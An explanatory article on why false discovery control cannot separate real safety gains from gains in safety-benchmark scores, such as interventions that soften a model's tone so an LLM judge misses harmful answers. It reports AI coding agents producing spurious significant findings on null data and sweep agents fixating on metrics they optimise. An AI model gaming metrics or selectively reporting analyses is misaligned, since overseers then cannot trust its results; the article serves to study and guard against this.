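# Why false discovery control cannot correct systematic divergence between safety metrics and safety

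## Safety metrics, automated sweeps and two kinds of error

False discovery control is a family of statistical methods for people who run many tests at once. Anyone who tries hundreds of ideas will find some that look good by luck, and these methods limit the share of accepted ideas that luck accounts for. AI safety research now faces this problem because AI agents can try hundreds or thousands of ways of making a model safer and keep the ones that score best. But a change to a model can also raise its score on a safety test reproducibly, however much data is collected, without making the model any safer. Whether false discovery control protects against such gains depends on exactly what the methods test.

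### Why researchers measure safety through stand-ins

A safety property is something we want to be true of a model in use, for example that it does not help people with harmful requests. A safety metric is a score used as a proxy for that property. Typically, researchers assemble a fixed set of harmful requests (a benchmark), collect the model's answers, and have a second language model, the judge, mark each answer as harmful or harmless. The metric is the share of answers marked harmful.

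Researchers can rarely observe a model's safety directly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer cannot put a possibly dangerous model where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Capabilities researchers can usually use a benchmark to measure, quickly and fairly directly, whether a model got better at a task. Safety researchers instead have to test something else, such as honesty in staged scenarios or the behaviour of a weaker model, and then judge how much they can infer about the model they care about.

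In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on a pass/fail rate and 68% test only isolated, single-turn exchanges. They call safety scores a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because designers first turn an abstract idea of safety into scenarios, then turn the scenarios into a number. They point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm, because the scale has usually not been checked against real outcomes. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise conclude that safety metrics can improve while the properties they are meant to measure remain uncertain.

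An intervention is one candidate change to a model or its training, such as a new set of training examples. In an automated sweep, AI agents propose, run and score a large set of interventions, and someone keeps the best. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes the basic loop. An agent forms a hypothesis, edits the code, launches the experiment and uses the evaluator's score to decide what to try next. Humans set up the loop but don't choose any of the trials. That paper aimed to improve training in general, but the loop works just as well when the score comes from a safety benchmark. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports on 1,601 methods proposed by agents, and notes that its evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment.

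Larger sweeps rely more heavily on the metric. A person who runs ten experiments may well read the model's answers and notice that a score went up for a silly reason. Across a thousand experiments, the score mostly determines which results are kept, and the agents are unlikely to report that it is misleading. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), which draws on two systems in industrial use, lists fixation on the metric as an unsolved problem and advises engineers not to expect an agent to question the metric it is optimising.

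### Splitting a measured effect into three parts

Suppose a sweep tests intervention number i by running the same benchmark on the model with and without it. Call the measured improvement Mᵢ, with the sign chosen so that a positive number means a safer score. Then

Mᵢ = Tᵢ + Bᵢ + Eᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the effect on the safety property, expressed on the metric's scale as the change in the rate of harmful answers that a perfect grader would count in real use. Nobody observes this number. Eᵢ is the sampling noise from testing on a finite number of questions, n. It averages to zero over repeated tests, and its variance falls as 1/n. Bᵢ is the systematic divergence, the part of the intervention's effect on the metric that is not an effect on the property. It does not depend on n.

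Researchers understand sampling noise well. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of it: which questions are in the benchmark, and which answers the model gives on a particular run. In one of Wang's examples, a model gets half the questions right on a 164-question coding benchmark, and the standard error of its score (the typical size of the noise) is about 4 percentage points. Two models tested separately would have to differ by about 11 points to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Comparing them question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Adding questions also helps, but the standard error falls only with the square root of their number, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many questions.

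None of this changes Bᵢ. Researchers who monitor the safety of medicines have faced the same problem for years. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same decomposition, into a true effect, a systematic error and random error. The paper simulates patients for whom an exposure had no effect on an outcome, but a third variable influenced both. As the sample grew, the confidence interval narrowed around a value above the true one, so more data made the wrong answer look more certain. The paper adjusts separately for systematic error and repeated testing, and in its real example, on records of H1N1 flu vaccinations, the adjustment for systematic error made the bigger difference.

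Some flaws in a metric do not contribute to Bᵢ. Mᵢ is a difference between two scores, so an error that adds the same amount to both cancels. *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) compares different errors using a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy, where the supplement raised haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. If a cheaper blood test reads too high by a fixed amount in both groups, the estimated effect does not change. If it reads 5% too high in both groups, the estimate rises to 7.2, but an ineffective supplement would still show no effect on average, and the false positive rate stays at about 5%. If only the treated group's test reads 5% too high, the estimate nearly doubles to 13.3, and an ineffective supplement produces a significant result in 48% of simulated trials.

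Statisticians call this last type of error differential because it differs between the treated and untreated groups. An error common to both groups can still distort the size of an effect, and in *Accelerometer measurement error in a randomized physical activity intervention trial* it made the intervention look weaker than it was. Differential error is worse because it can make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none.

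An intervention can change measurement error even when a trial measures both groups the same way. Aaby and Siddique (2021), in *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet*, discuss trials that advise people to eat better and then ask them what they ate. Participants may adjust their answers to look compliant. In a simulation based on a real hypertension study, the treated group's true reduction in sodium intake was 22%, but a small change in how that group reported its diet made the reduction look like 32%.

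The same thing can happen with a judge. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30 of every 100 harmful requests, and a judge misses one harmful answer in ten, so it flags 27. One intervention reduces the harmful answers to 20, of which the judge flags 18. The measured gain is 9 points, with T = 10 and B = −1. Another intervention leaves all 30 harmful answers in place but teaches the model a milder tone, and in that tone the judge misses four in ten. It again flags 18, so the measured gain is still 9 points, but now T = 0 and B = 9. The judge's original miss rate caused little error because it applied both before and after the first intervention. The second intervention caused a larger error because it raised the miss rate.

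### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same number, and valid if that number represents what it is supposed to represent. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

Metrics for abstract properties such as safety or intelligence need construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. For that paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which is the least one would want for reliability. Some evidence of validity was offered for 53.4%, but even a suggestion that the design captured users'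 intentions better was enough to count. Most of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Construct validity matters because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues, users care about whether a system can do mathematics rather than how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

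With judges, a validity problem is easy to mistake for a reliability problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, scored 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three different judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Adding more judges shrinks the judge's share because their disagreements average out, but adding more items does not. Even judges that agree can be wrong, for example if the milder tone misleads all of them. Messing states that finding out whether a judge is right takes outside evidence, such as human labels.

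*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks for the same concept rank the models in a similar order. For capabilities such as reasoning, they mostly did. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations varied widely and were often near or below zero. In a further comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used a language model as judge than if both targeted the same concept. The paper does not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like refusal may have several dimensions and two good tests could measure different ones. Still, if two refusal benchmarks can rank the same models in unrelated orders, a sweep that finds a gain on one of them provides only weak evidence about refusal in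 general.

### Two null hypotheses

A statistical test uses a p-value to measure how well the data fit a null hypothesis, usually the claim that nothing has improved. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* defines the p-value as the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true and all the test's assumptions hold. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis. The article also warns that measurement error can make p-values misleading when the research question is about cause and effect.

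Each intervention in a sweep has two null hypotheses. The metric null for intervention i is that it does not improve the expected score on the metric (Tᵢ + Bᵢ ≤ 0). The target null is that it does not improve the safety property (Tᵢ ≤ 0). A p-value computed from benchmark scores is a p-value for the metric null. The judge in the earlier example flagged 27 answers in 100 before an intervention and 18 in 100 after. With 1,000 requests in each run, the p-value is the same, below one in a million, whether the intervention removed harmful answers or merely softened them. The metric null is false in both cases, but the target null is false only for the intervention that removed harmful answers.

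Medical researchers met this difficulty early, because trials often use a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome that matters, such as strokes. *Informed decision‐making* recounts the statistician Ross Prentice's 1989 definition, under which a surrogate is good enough if a test of the null hypothesis on the surrogate is also a valid test of the null hypothesis on the true outcome. This is a strong demand for a sweep, because Tᵢ + Bᵢ must be zero or below whenever Tᵢ is, for every intervention the agents might come up with. According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Prentice's criteria remain conceptually important but are of limited use in practice.

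An example with round numbers makes the stakes easier to follow. Let a sweep test 1,000 interventions, made up as follows.

| Interventions | Improves the metric? | Improves the property? | Metric null | Target null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | yes | yes | false | false |
| 150 | yes | no | false | true |
| 750 | no | no | true | true |

The proportions are invented, and a real sweep could have far fewer or far more interventions in the middle row. It would probably also include some that make the model safer without changing the metric. The example omits these because a sweep would seldom select them, and the concern here is with the interventions that get accepted.

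The metric null is true for 750 of the interventions and the target null for 900. The difference is the 150 in the middle row, which improve the benchmark but not the property. A careful researcher with 1,000 p-values would correct for multiple comparisons, for instance with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many. Such a correction is aimed at the 750. It does not address the 150, because their benchmark gains are real.

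## What false discovery control does

Suppose a sweep tests 1,000 interventions and none of them improves the metric. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will still look like improvements. A bigger benchmark would make these spurious gains smaller but not reduce their number, because the 5% level sets the rate of false alarms whatever the sample size. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) does the same calculation for an AI system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight, and finds roughly 100 false alarms. Even with 20 tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

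### Limiting the chance of an error, or the share of errors

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests at 5%, an intervention needs a p-value below 0.00005. Each useless intervention then has at most a 0.00005 chance of passing. There are at most 1,000 of them, so the chance of even one false discovery is at most 1,000 × 0.00005, or 5%, however the tests are related to each other.

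That guarantee is strong, but it causes researchers to miss many real effects. Someone screening ideas for further study would usually rather accept a few false leads among 200 candidates than lose most of the good ones. In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed instead limiting the share of discoveries that are false. If a procedure makes R discoveries and V of them are false, the false discovery rate is the average of V/R over repetitions of the whole exercise, counting V/R as zero when there are no discoveries.

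*False Discovery Rate Control*, a textbook chapter on large-scale testing, compares the two approaches on data from a prostate study with 6,033 genes. With both limits set at 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure picked out 28 genes, compared with nine for Hochberg's step-up procedure, which like Bonferroni limits the chance of even one error.

### Benjamini-Hochberg on ten p-values

Suppose we test ten interventions and want a false discovery rate of at most q = 10%. We sort the p-values from smallest to largest and give the p-value at rank i a threshold of i × q/N, where N is the number of tests. Here the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10.

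| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below its threshold? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.04 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.072 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.10 | no | no |

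Next we find the lowest row in which the p-value is at or below its threshold, which is rank 5. We accept that intervention and everything ranked above it, including rank 4, even though its p-value is above its own threshold. Bonferroni at the same 10% level would require a p-value of 0.01 or less, so we would accept only the first two.

The result depends on how many interventions the researchers tested. If these ten came from a sweep of 100, and the other 90 all had p-values above 0.10, the thresholds would be one-tenth as high and only the first intervention would survive. Researchers therefore need to record the failures in a sweep, because running the procedure on the promising results alone makes the thresholds far too high.

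### Why the procedure works

Let N₀ be the number of true null hypotheses among the N tests, and let π₀ = N₀/N. *False Discovery Rate Control* proves that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has a false discovery rate of exactly π₀q when the p-values of the true nulls are independent and uniform (equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1).

Let R(t) be the number of p-values at or below a cut-off t. If all N nulls were true, we would expect N × t of their p-values to fall below t, so N × t/R(t) is a pessimistic estimate of the share of false discoveries. The procedure amounts to choosing the largest t for which this estimate is at most q. Since only N₀ of the nulls are true, we should expect N₀ × t false discoveries, which is smaller than N × t by the factor π₀ and gives a false discovery rate of π₀q.

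This argument has a gap, because the procedure picks t using the data and might pick a cut-off with an unusual number of false discoveries below it. The proof closes the gap by tracking the ratio a(t)/t, where a(t) is the number of true nulls with p-values at or below t. If the cut-off is lowered from t to s, each true null below t has a probability of exactly s/t of also being below s. This step requires the true nulls to have uniform p-values. On average, a(s) is therefore a(t) × s/t, so the ratio a(s)/s equals a(t)/t.

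So the ratio a(t)/t has no tendency to rise or fall as the cut-off comes down, which makes it a martingale. A rule for when to stop lowering the cut-off cannot change the ratio's average, provided the rule uses only what has happened so far. At t = 1 all N₀ true nulls are below the cut-off, so the ratio starts at N₀ and still averages N₀ where the procedure stops. At that point R = N × t/q, so the share of false discoveries is a(t)/R = (q/N) × a(t)/t, which averages q × N₀/N, or π₀q.

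If the p-values of true nulls crowd towards zero, more than a fraction s/t of them survive each lowering of the cut-off, and the false discovery rate can exceed the limit. In a sweep, p-values crowd towards 1 when an intervention makes the score worse, but this only makes the procedure more cautious. The textbook chapter regards most limitations of the theorem as unimportant in practice, except the choice of null hypothesis, which it calls crucial. For p-values computed from benchmark scores, the null hypothesis is the metric null.

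### The sweep of 1,000 interventions

In the earlier example, 250 of 1,000 interventions improve the metric and 750 do not, so π₀ = 0.75. Suppose the benchmark is large enough for all 250 real gains to pass easily. With q = 10%, the procedure makes about 270 discoveries, of which about 20 are noise, and this 7.5% rate matches the formula.

With a smaller benchmark, the procedure would find fewer real gains, but the share of flukes among its discoveries would stay the same. If each real gain were three times its standard error, the procedure would make about 227 discoveries, 210 of them real gains and 17 flukes. Bonferroni at 5% would find only about 47 of the real gains, with a 4% chance of including any fluke.

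Correction matters most when few interventions improve the metric. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 interventions improved it, all by a wide margin. Testing each one at 5% would find the 10 real gains and about 50 flukes, so five in six discoveries would be luck. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% would find the same 10 real gains and, on average, about one fluke. Without a correction like this, researchers would waste time trying to build on results that were mostly sampling noise.

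The guarantee concerns an average over sweeps, so the share of false discoveries in a single sweep can exceed 10%. If no intervention in a sweep improves the metric, every discovery is false, and the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at 10% by making discoveries in only one such sweep out of ten. The procedure also does not adjust the scores of the interventions it accepts, although luck tends to inflate the highest ones.

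### Tests that arrive in sequence or depend on each other

Benjamini-Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but an automated sweep often has to decide about one intervention before it proposes the next. Sargsyan handles this with a procedure called LORD. Each test uses up some of an error allowance, each discovery restores some, and the threshold for the next test depends on when the earlier discoveries occurred. In one worked example, the second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass an ordinary 5% test, but the LORD threshold is 0.00247. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing everything at 5% led to a false discovery rate of 41%. Sargsyan's system kept the rate near 1%, below its 5% target.

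The system also keeps the final test data away from the code that the language model writes. If that code trained on the test data, its p-values would be too small, and Sargsyan warns that "No amount of FDR correction can rescue a biased p-value."

Dependence between tests is a separate problem. Interventions in a safety sweep usually share a benchmark and a baseline run, so if the original model happens to score badly in that run, every intervention looks better. The textbook chapter calls independence "usually an unrealistic assumption". Benjamini-Hochberg still works under some forms of positive dependence, roughly when the test statistics of the true nulls have no negative correlations, but according to the chapter even this is unlikely to hold often. The chapter also gives a version that doesn't require independence but uses lower thresholds, and describes the reduction as severe. At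 rank 28, the threshold is almost four times lower.

E-values offer another way around the problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains them as the outcome of a bet. You start with one dollar and bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null is true, you should not expect to make money, so ending up with 50 dollars suggests that it is false.

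The formula E = κ × p^(κ−1) converts a p-value into an e-value, for any κ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. With κ = ½, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.0001 becomes 50. E-values from successive batches of fresh data can be multiplied, so two batches with e-values of 5 give a combined e-value of 25. P-values can't be combined this way, which makes e-values convenient for an agent that looks at early results before deciding which hypotheses to test further.

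The e-BH procedure is the counterpart of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the e-value at rank k is at least N/(q × k), and accepts the top k as discoveries. With N = 1,000 tests and q = 10%, a lone discovery needs an e-value of at least 10,000, but if there are 250 discoveries, each needs only 40.

If the procedure makes R discoveries, each has an e-value E of at least N/(q × R), so 1/R is at most q × E/N. Each false discovery adds 1/R to the share of discoveries that are false, which is at most q × E/N. Summing over the N₀ true nulls, whose e-values average at most 1, gives a false discovery rate of at most q × N₀/N, or π₀q again. The proof does not require independence, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the quantities are correlated. It does require null e-values to average at most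 1, just as the earlier proof required uniform p-values.

This flexibility reduces power. In the example, the e-value of 40 at rank 250 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00016 under the formula with κ = ½, while Benjamini-Hochberg would accept a p-value of 0.025. A boosted version of e-BH recovers some of this power when researchers know how the e-values behave under the null.

### False discoveries in searches by language models

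Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied e-BH to agents that look for patterns in the behaviour of other models. In one of their five tasks, an agent proposes hypotheses about when an image generator draws orange cats. One hypothesis that held up was that prompts describing a gentle cat produce more orange cats than prompts describing an angry one.

The team started with five existing search methods in which the agent reports whatever patterns it thinks it has found, without a statistical test. The false discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95, so even the better methods were wrong in about two of every five patterns they reported. The researchers then used half of each method's query budget for the search and half for testing the results on fresh queries, and applied e-BH with a limit of 0.1. On average, the rates fell to around that limit, but some combinations stayed above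 it, including one at 0.29 on a task about whether generated people are right-handed. The researchers suggest that some hypotheses may not have been properly testable.

Adding e-BH to existing searches cut true discoveries by 36% on average, partly because e-BH needs the number of hypotheses in advance, and a cautious guess that turns out too high means every hypothesis needs stronger evidence. The team's method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee valid, its main version hides the target model's answers from the agent that picks the next hypothesis, and shows the agent only whether the evidence so far is weak, moderate or strong. DISCO made about seven true discoveries per run on both the text and the image tasks, compared with a little over four for the most similar method that fixes the number in advance. It also made more than the original searches did with the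 same query budget, and its estimated false discovery rate was about 1% or lower. A search designed around the statistics can therefore avoid the 36% loss.

The researchers had no list of the models' real behaviours, so they checked whether each discovery was true by testing the reported pattern again on 100 fresh queries, with the same target model and automated raters to score the outputs. They counted a pattern as true if the new p-value was 0.05 or less. This is a good check for flukes, because a pattern that appeared by luck in one set of queries will usually disappear in another. But it doesn't test the raters. If a rater makes the same mistake on every set of queries, the resulting pattern will replicate and count as a true discovery.

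This hardly matters for some tasks, such as comparing the lengths of English and French recipes, because counting words takes no judgement. It matters more for a task that looks for overconfidence on disputed topics by checking whether an answer contains any hedging words from a list. A model that expressed its doubts in words not on the list would look overconfident in both the first test and the re-test. A re-test would likewise confirm the false gain in the earlier example, where a milder tone misled the judge.

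### When the agent chooses the analysis

All the procedures so far assume that someone has recorded every test. An agent that tries 30 analyses and reports only the best one leaves the other 29 unrecorded. To measure how badly this can distort results, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine kinds of outcome, which included earnings, hours worked and health. They asked four AI agents for a compelling and defensible finding. GPT-6-Luna reported a statistically significant result in 98% of runs, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. A valid test chosen in advance would have done so in about 5%.

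The agents often tried to correct for this themselves, but unreliably. In a reanalysis of a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the researchers reran the agent on random parts of the data, its count varied from 6 to 194. An agent's count also leaves out the analyses it would have tried if the data had looked different, which should be included.

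The paper's solution takes advantage of the fact that researchers can reset an agent and run it again. Suppose an agent has chosen an analysis with p-value p. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the chosen analysis on each. They sort the subsamples into those where its p-value is p or smaller and those where it is larger. Then they let a fresh copy of the agent loose on subsamples from both groups and count how often it chooses the same analysis. The corrected p-value is

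p × (chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is this small) / (overall chance of choosing it)

If the agent's choice has nothing to do with the results, the two chances are equal and the p-value doesn't change. If the agent prefers analyses with favorable results, the p-value goes up. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. It too assumes that p-values are uniform when there is no real effect and no selection, meaning that the chance of a p-value of p or less is p.

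In one application, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data from 46 countries on immigration and support for welfare. It tried six outcomes, chose the one with the clearest negative estimate, and reported a p-value of 0.0123. In the replays, it chose that analysis again in 79 of 500 subsamples where the result looked at least as strong (15.8%), but in only 32 of 500 where it looked weaker. Weighting the two groups by how common they would be if there were no effect gives an overall chance of about 6.5% that it would choose this analysis. Multiplying the reported p-value by the ratio of 15.8% to this overall chance, which is 2.42, gives a corrected p-value of about 0.03. The evidence is weaker than reported but still significant at the 5% level.

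On the simulated employment trials, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three published studies, where the researchers had ensured that the treatment had no effect, it reduced the rate from 97% to 5.9%. The correction needed hundreds of replays for each finding, and it missed some real effects. When the researchers gave the simulated programme a true effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of trials, while an employment test specified in advance detected one in 78.8%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%.

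Replaying an agent therefore accounts for a form of luck that Benjamini-Hochberg cannot when nobody knows how many analyses the agent might have tried. But Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the chosen analysis would have had a valid p-value if someone had fixed it in advance, and they draw every subsample from the original dataset. If that dataset records an outcome wrongly, the subsamples contain the same error, and the agent will find the same false effect no matter how often they replay it.

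## Why the guarantee stops at the metric

False discovery control relies on valid p-values or something equivalent, and a p-value is valid only for a particular null hypothesis. A p-value computed from benchmark scores can be valid for the metric null but invalid for the target null.

### How a useless intervention becomes significant

Suppose an intervention leaves the number of harmful answers unchanged but makes the judge miss more of them, so it flags 26 in 100 instead of 27. Then T = 0 and B = 1 point. The target null is true, so a valid test at the 5% level would reject it at most 5% of the time. The ordinary one-sided test on the benchmark scores behaves as follows.

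| Requests in each run | Standard error of the gain | Chance of a p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 48% |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | over 99.9% |

With 100,000 requests, a typical p-value is about one in five million.

The test divides the measured gain by its standard error, so on average the result is (T + B) divided by the standard error, where T is the true safety gain and B is the metric's bias. If T is zero and B is positive, more requests shrink the standard error but not B, so the ratio keeps growing and the p-value tends to zero. A smaller B means this takes more data.

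The proof that Benjamini-Hochberg works needs p-values that are uniform under true nulls. If "true null" means "true target null", the proof fails because these p-values crowd towards zero. E-values fail in a similar way. Suppose someone bets against the target null at odds that are fair only if the metric doesn't change. They should expect to make money even though the target null is true, and each new batch of data multiplies their expected winnings again.

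### The target false share

We can work out how many of a sweep's discoveries fail to improve the safety property. Benjamini-Hochberg at level q gives an average share of π₀q discoveries that are flukes, where π₀ is the proportion of interventions that do not improve the metric. The remaining share, 1 − π₀q, consists of interventions that really do improve the metric. Let φ be the fraction of these that do not improve the property. If the flukes do not improve it either, then

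target false share = π₀q + (1 − π₀q) × φ

This treats φ as a fixed number, which is reasonable for a large sweep with many discoveries. It also leaves out the occasional intervention that makes the model safer but lowers its score, and is accepted by chance.

In the running example, 150 of the 250 metric gains do not improve the property. If the benchmark is large enough to detect all 250, φ = 150/250 = 0.6. At q = 10%, the target false share is 0.075 + 0.925 × 0.6 = 0.63.

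| Procedure | Flukes | Metric-only gains | Real gains | Target false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each test at 5%, no correction | 38 | 150 | 100 | 65% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 10% | 20 | 150 | 100 | 63% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 1% | 2 | 150 | 100 | 60% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 0.1% | 0.2 | 150 | 100 | 60% |

Making q a hundred times smaller removes nearly all the flukes but lowers the target false share by only three percentage points. The share cannot fall below φ, however small q is.

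The correction makes a much bigger difference in the earlier case where only 10 of the 1,000 interventions improve the metric. If 6 of those 10 do not improve the property, the target false share is 93% without a correction, and Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% lowers it to 64%. The correction is well worth making, but even removing every fluke would leave the share at φ, which is 60%.

### What more data does

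A bigger benchmark can raise the target false share. Suppose that in the earlier sweep with 250 metric gains, the metric-only gains are a little under half as large as the real ones. On a benchmark of moderate size, the sweep might detect 90% of the real gains but only 30% of the metric-only gains. The discoveries would then include 90 real gains and 45 metric-only gains, so φ is one third. Including flukes, there are about 146 discoveries, and the target false share is 38%.

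If the benchmark were large enough for the sweep to detect every gain, the number of discoveries would rise to 270. Of the 124 new ones, 10 would be real gains, 105 metric-only gains and 9 flukes. The target false share would rise from 38% to 63%, because the small benchmark missed metric-only gains that happened to be small. Quadrupling the benchmark would be enough to raise the share to about 61%.

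More data helps if the metric-only gains are larger than the real ones. If the small benchmark detected 30% of the real gains and 90% of the metric-only gains, the target false share would start at 83% and fall to 63% with more data. Both cases end at the same share, which depends on how many interventions of each kind the agents proposed. The benchmark scores don't show which case a sweep is in.

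### Replication and fresh test questions

Replication draws a new value of E for each intervention but leaves B unchanged. Suppose researchers re-test all 270 discoveries on an equally large set of new questions from the same source, using the same judge, and keep those that pass at the 5% level. About one of the 20 flukes passes, as do all 250 metric gains, including the 150 that do not improve the property. The target false share is now 151/251, or 60%.

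Fresh questions do keep an agent from fitting the particular questions in a fixed benchmark, which can happen when it uses the scores to design its next intervention. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, show how to prevent this without new questions. Their system, REUSE, tells the agent only whether a proposed change was accepted, never the score, so the agent's later proposals can depend on the benchmark only through the history of acceptances. REUSE divides its error allowance among all the histories that could have occurred. There are 2,880 of these after ten rounds with eight proposals each and two acceptances in total.

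In a test of REUSE, a language model repeatedly modified a program for classifying forest cover. Under the other promotion rules tested, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not improvements when measured on 50,000 examples kept out of the search. With REUSE the figure was 0%, and the final program was almost as accurate as the best one produced under the other rules.

REUSE's theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change is a "genuine population improvement", where α is an error level chosen in advance. Sun and colleagues define this as a higher expected score over the population of tasks from which the benchmark was drawn. For the forest program, that is close to what a user wants, since the score records whether the program classified each example correctly. But the theorem holds whatever the score means. If the score is a judge's verdict on whether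 an answer is harmful, a change only has to earn better verdicts on average over that population, so a change with T = 0 and B > 0 qualifies.

Testing on different requests, or replacing the judge with human graders, changes the metric and therefore B. This helps to the extent that the new metric does not share the old one's errors.

### Two worlds with identical scores

This limit applies to every procedure that uses only the scores, not just Benjamini-Hochberg, as we can show by comparing two possible worlds.

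Suppose each intervention i in a sweep raises the expected score by μᵢ > 0. In the genuine world, the entire gain is an improvement in safety, so Tᵢ = μᵢ and Bᵢ = 0. In the hollow world, none of it is, so Tᵢ = 0 and Bᵢ = μᵢ. The sum Tᵢ + Bᵢ is the same in both worlds. If the sampling noise also has the same distribution, then every possible set of scores has the same probability in both worlds.

Suppose a procedure takes the scores, returns a list of discoveries, and is guaranteed to keep the target false share at or below q in every world, including the hollow one.

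1. In the hollow world every target null is true. If the procedure makes any discoveries at all, 100% of them are false.
2. The target false share in the hollow world is therefore simply the probability that the procedure makes at least one discovery. To keep its promise, the procedure must make this probability at most q.
3. The scores have the same distribution in the genuine world, and the procedure sees nothing else. So it also makes a discovery there with a probability of at most q.

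In the genuine world every intervention works, yet a procedure with q = 10% must return an empty list at least 90% of the time, so it has at most a 10% chance of detecting any particular improvement. A procedure that ignored the scores and accepted every intervention in a random 10% of sweeps would do just as well.

The result is nearly the same even if only some of the gains are hollow. Suppose 60% of the metric gains are hollow and no procedure can tell which ones from the scores. Then, on average, 60% of any non-empty list a procedure returns will be hollow. An empty list counts as having no false discoveries, so a procedure can bring the average down to 10% only by returning an empty list in at least five sweeps out of six.

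For the same reason, researchers cannot estimate φ from the scores. φ is 0 in the genuine world and 1 in the hollow one, but the scores look the same in both. Estimating φ therefore requires other evidence.

The proof makes two assumptions, and its conclusion can be avoided by relaxing either one. First, it assumes that the procedure uses only the metric data. Someone who reads the model's answers, or directly audits some of the discoveries, has information that differs between the worlds. Second, it assumes that B can be any size. If we knew that B could never exceed 2 points, a reliable gain of 5 points could not be hollow, and we could test for gains above 2 points.

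Earlier trials can also help. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a method that uses them to estimate how well offline evaluation scores predict real outcomes, and then uses the scores to decide whether to release a change. In simulations with a 5% limit on wrongly released changes, the actual rate averaged 3.3% with 100 earlier trials and 2.7% with 400, although some individual collections of trials had higher rates. This is consistent with the proof because the earlier trials supply information about real outcomes. The method requires new interventions to resemble the old ones.

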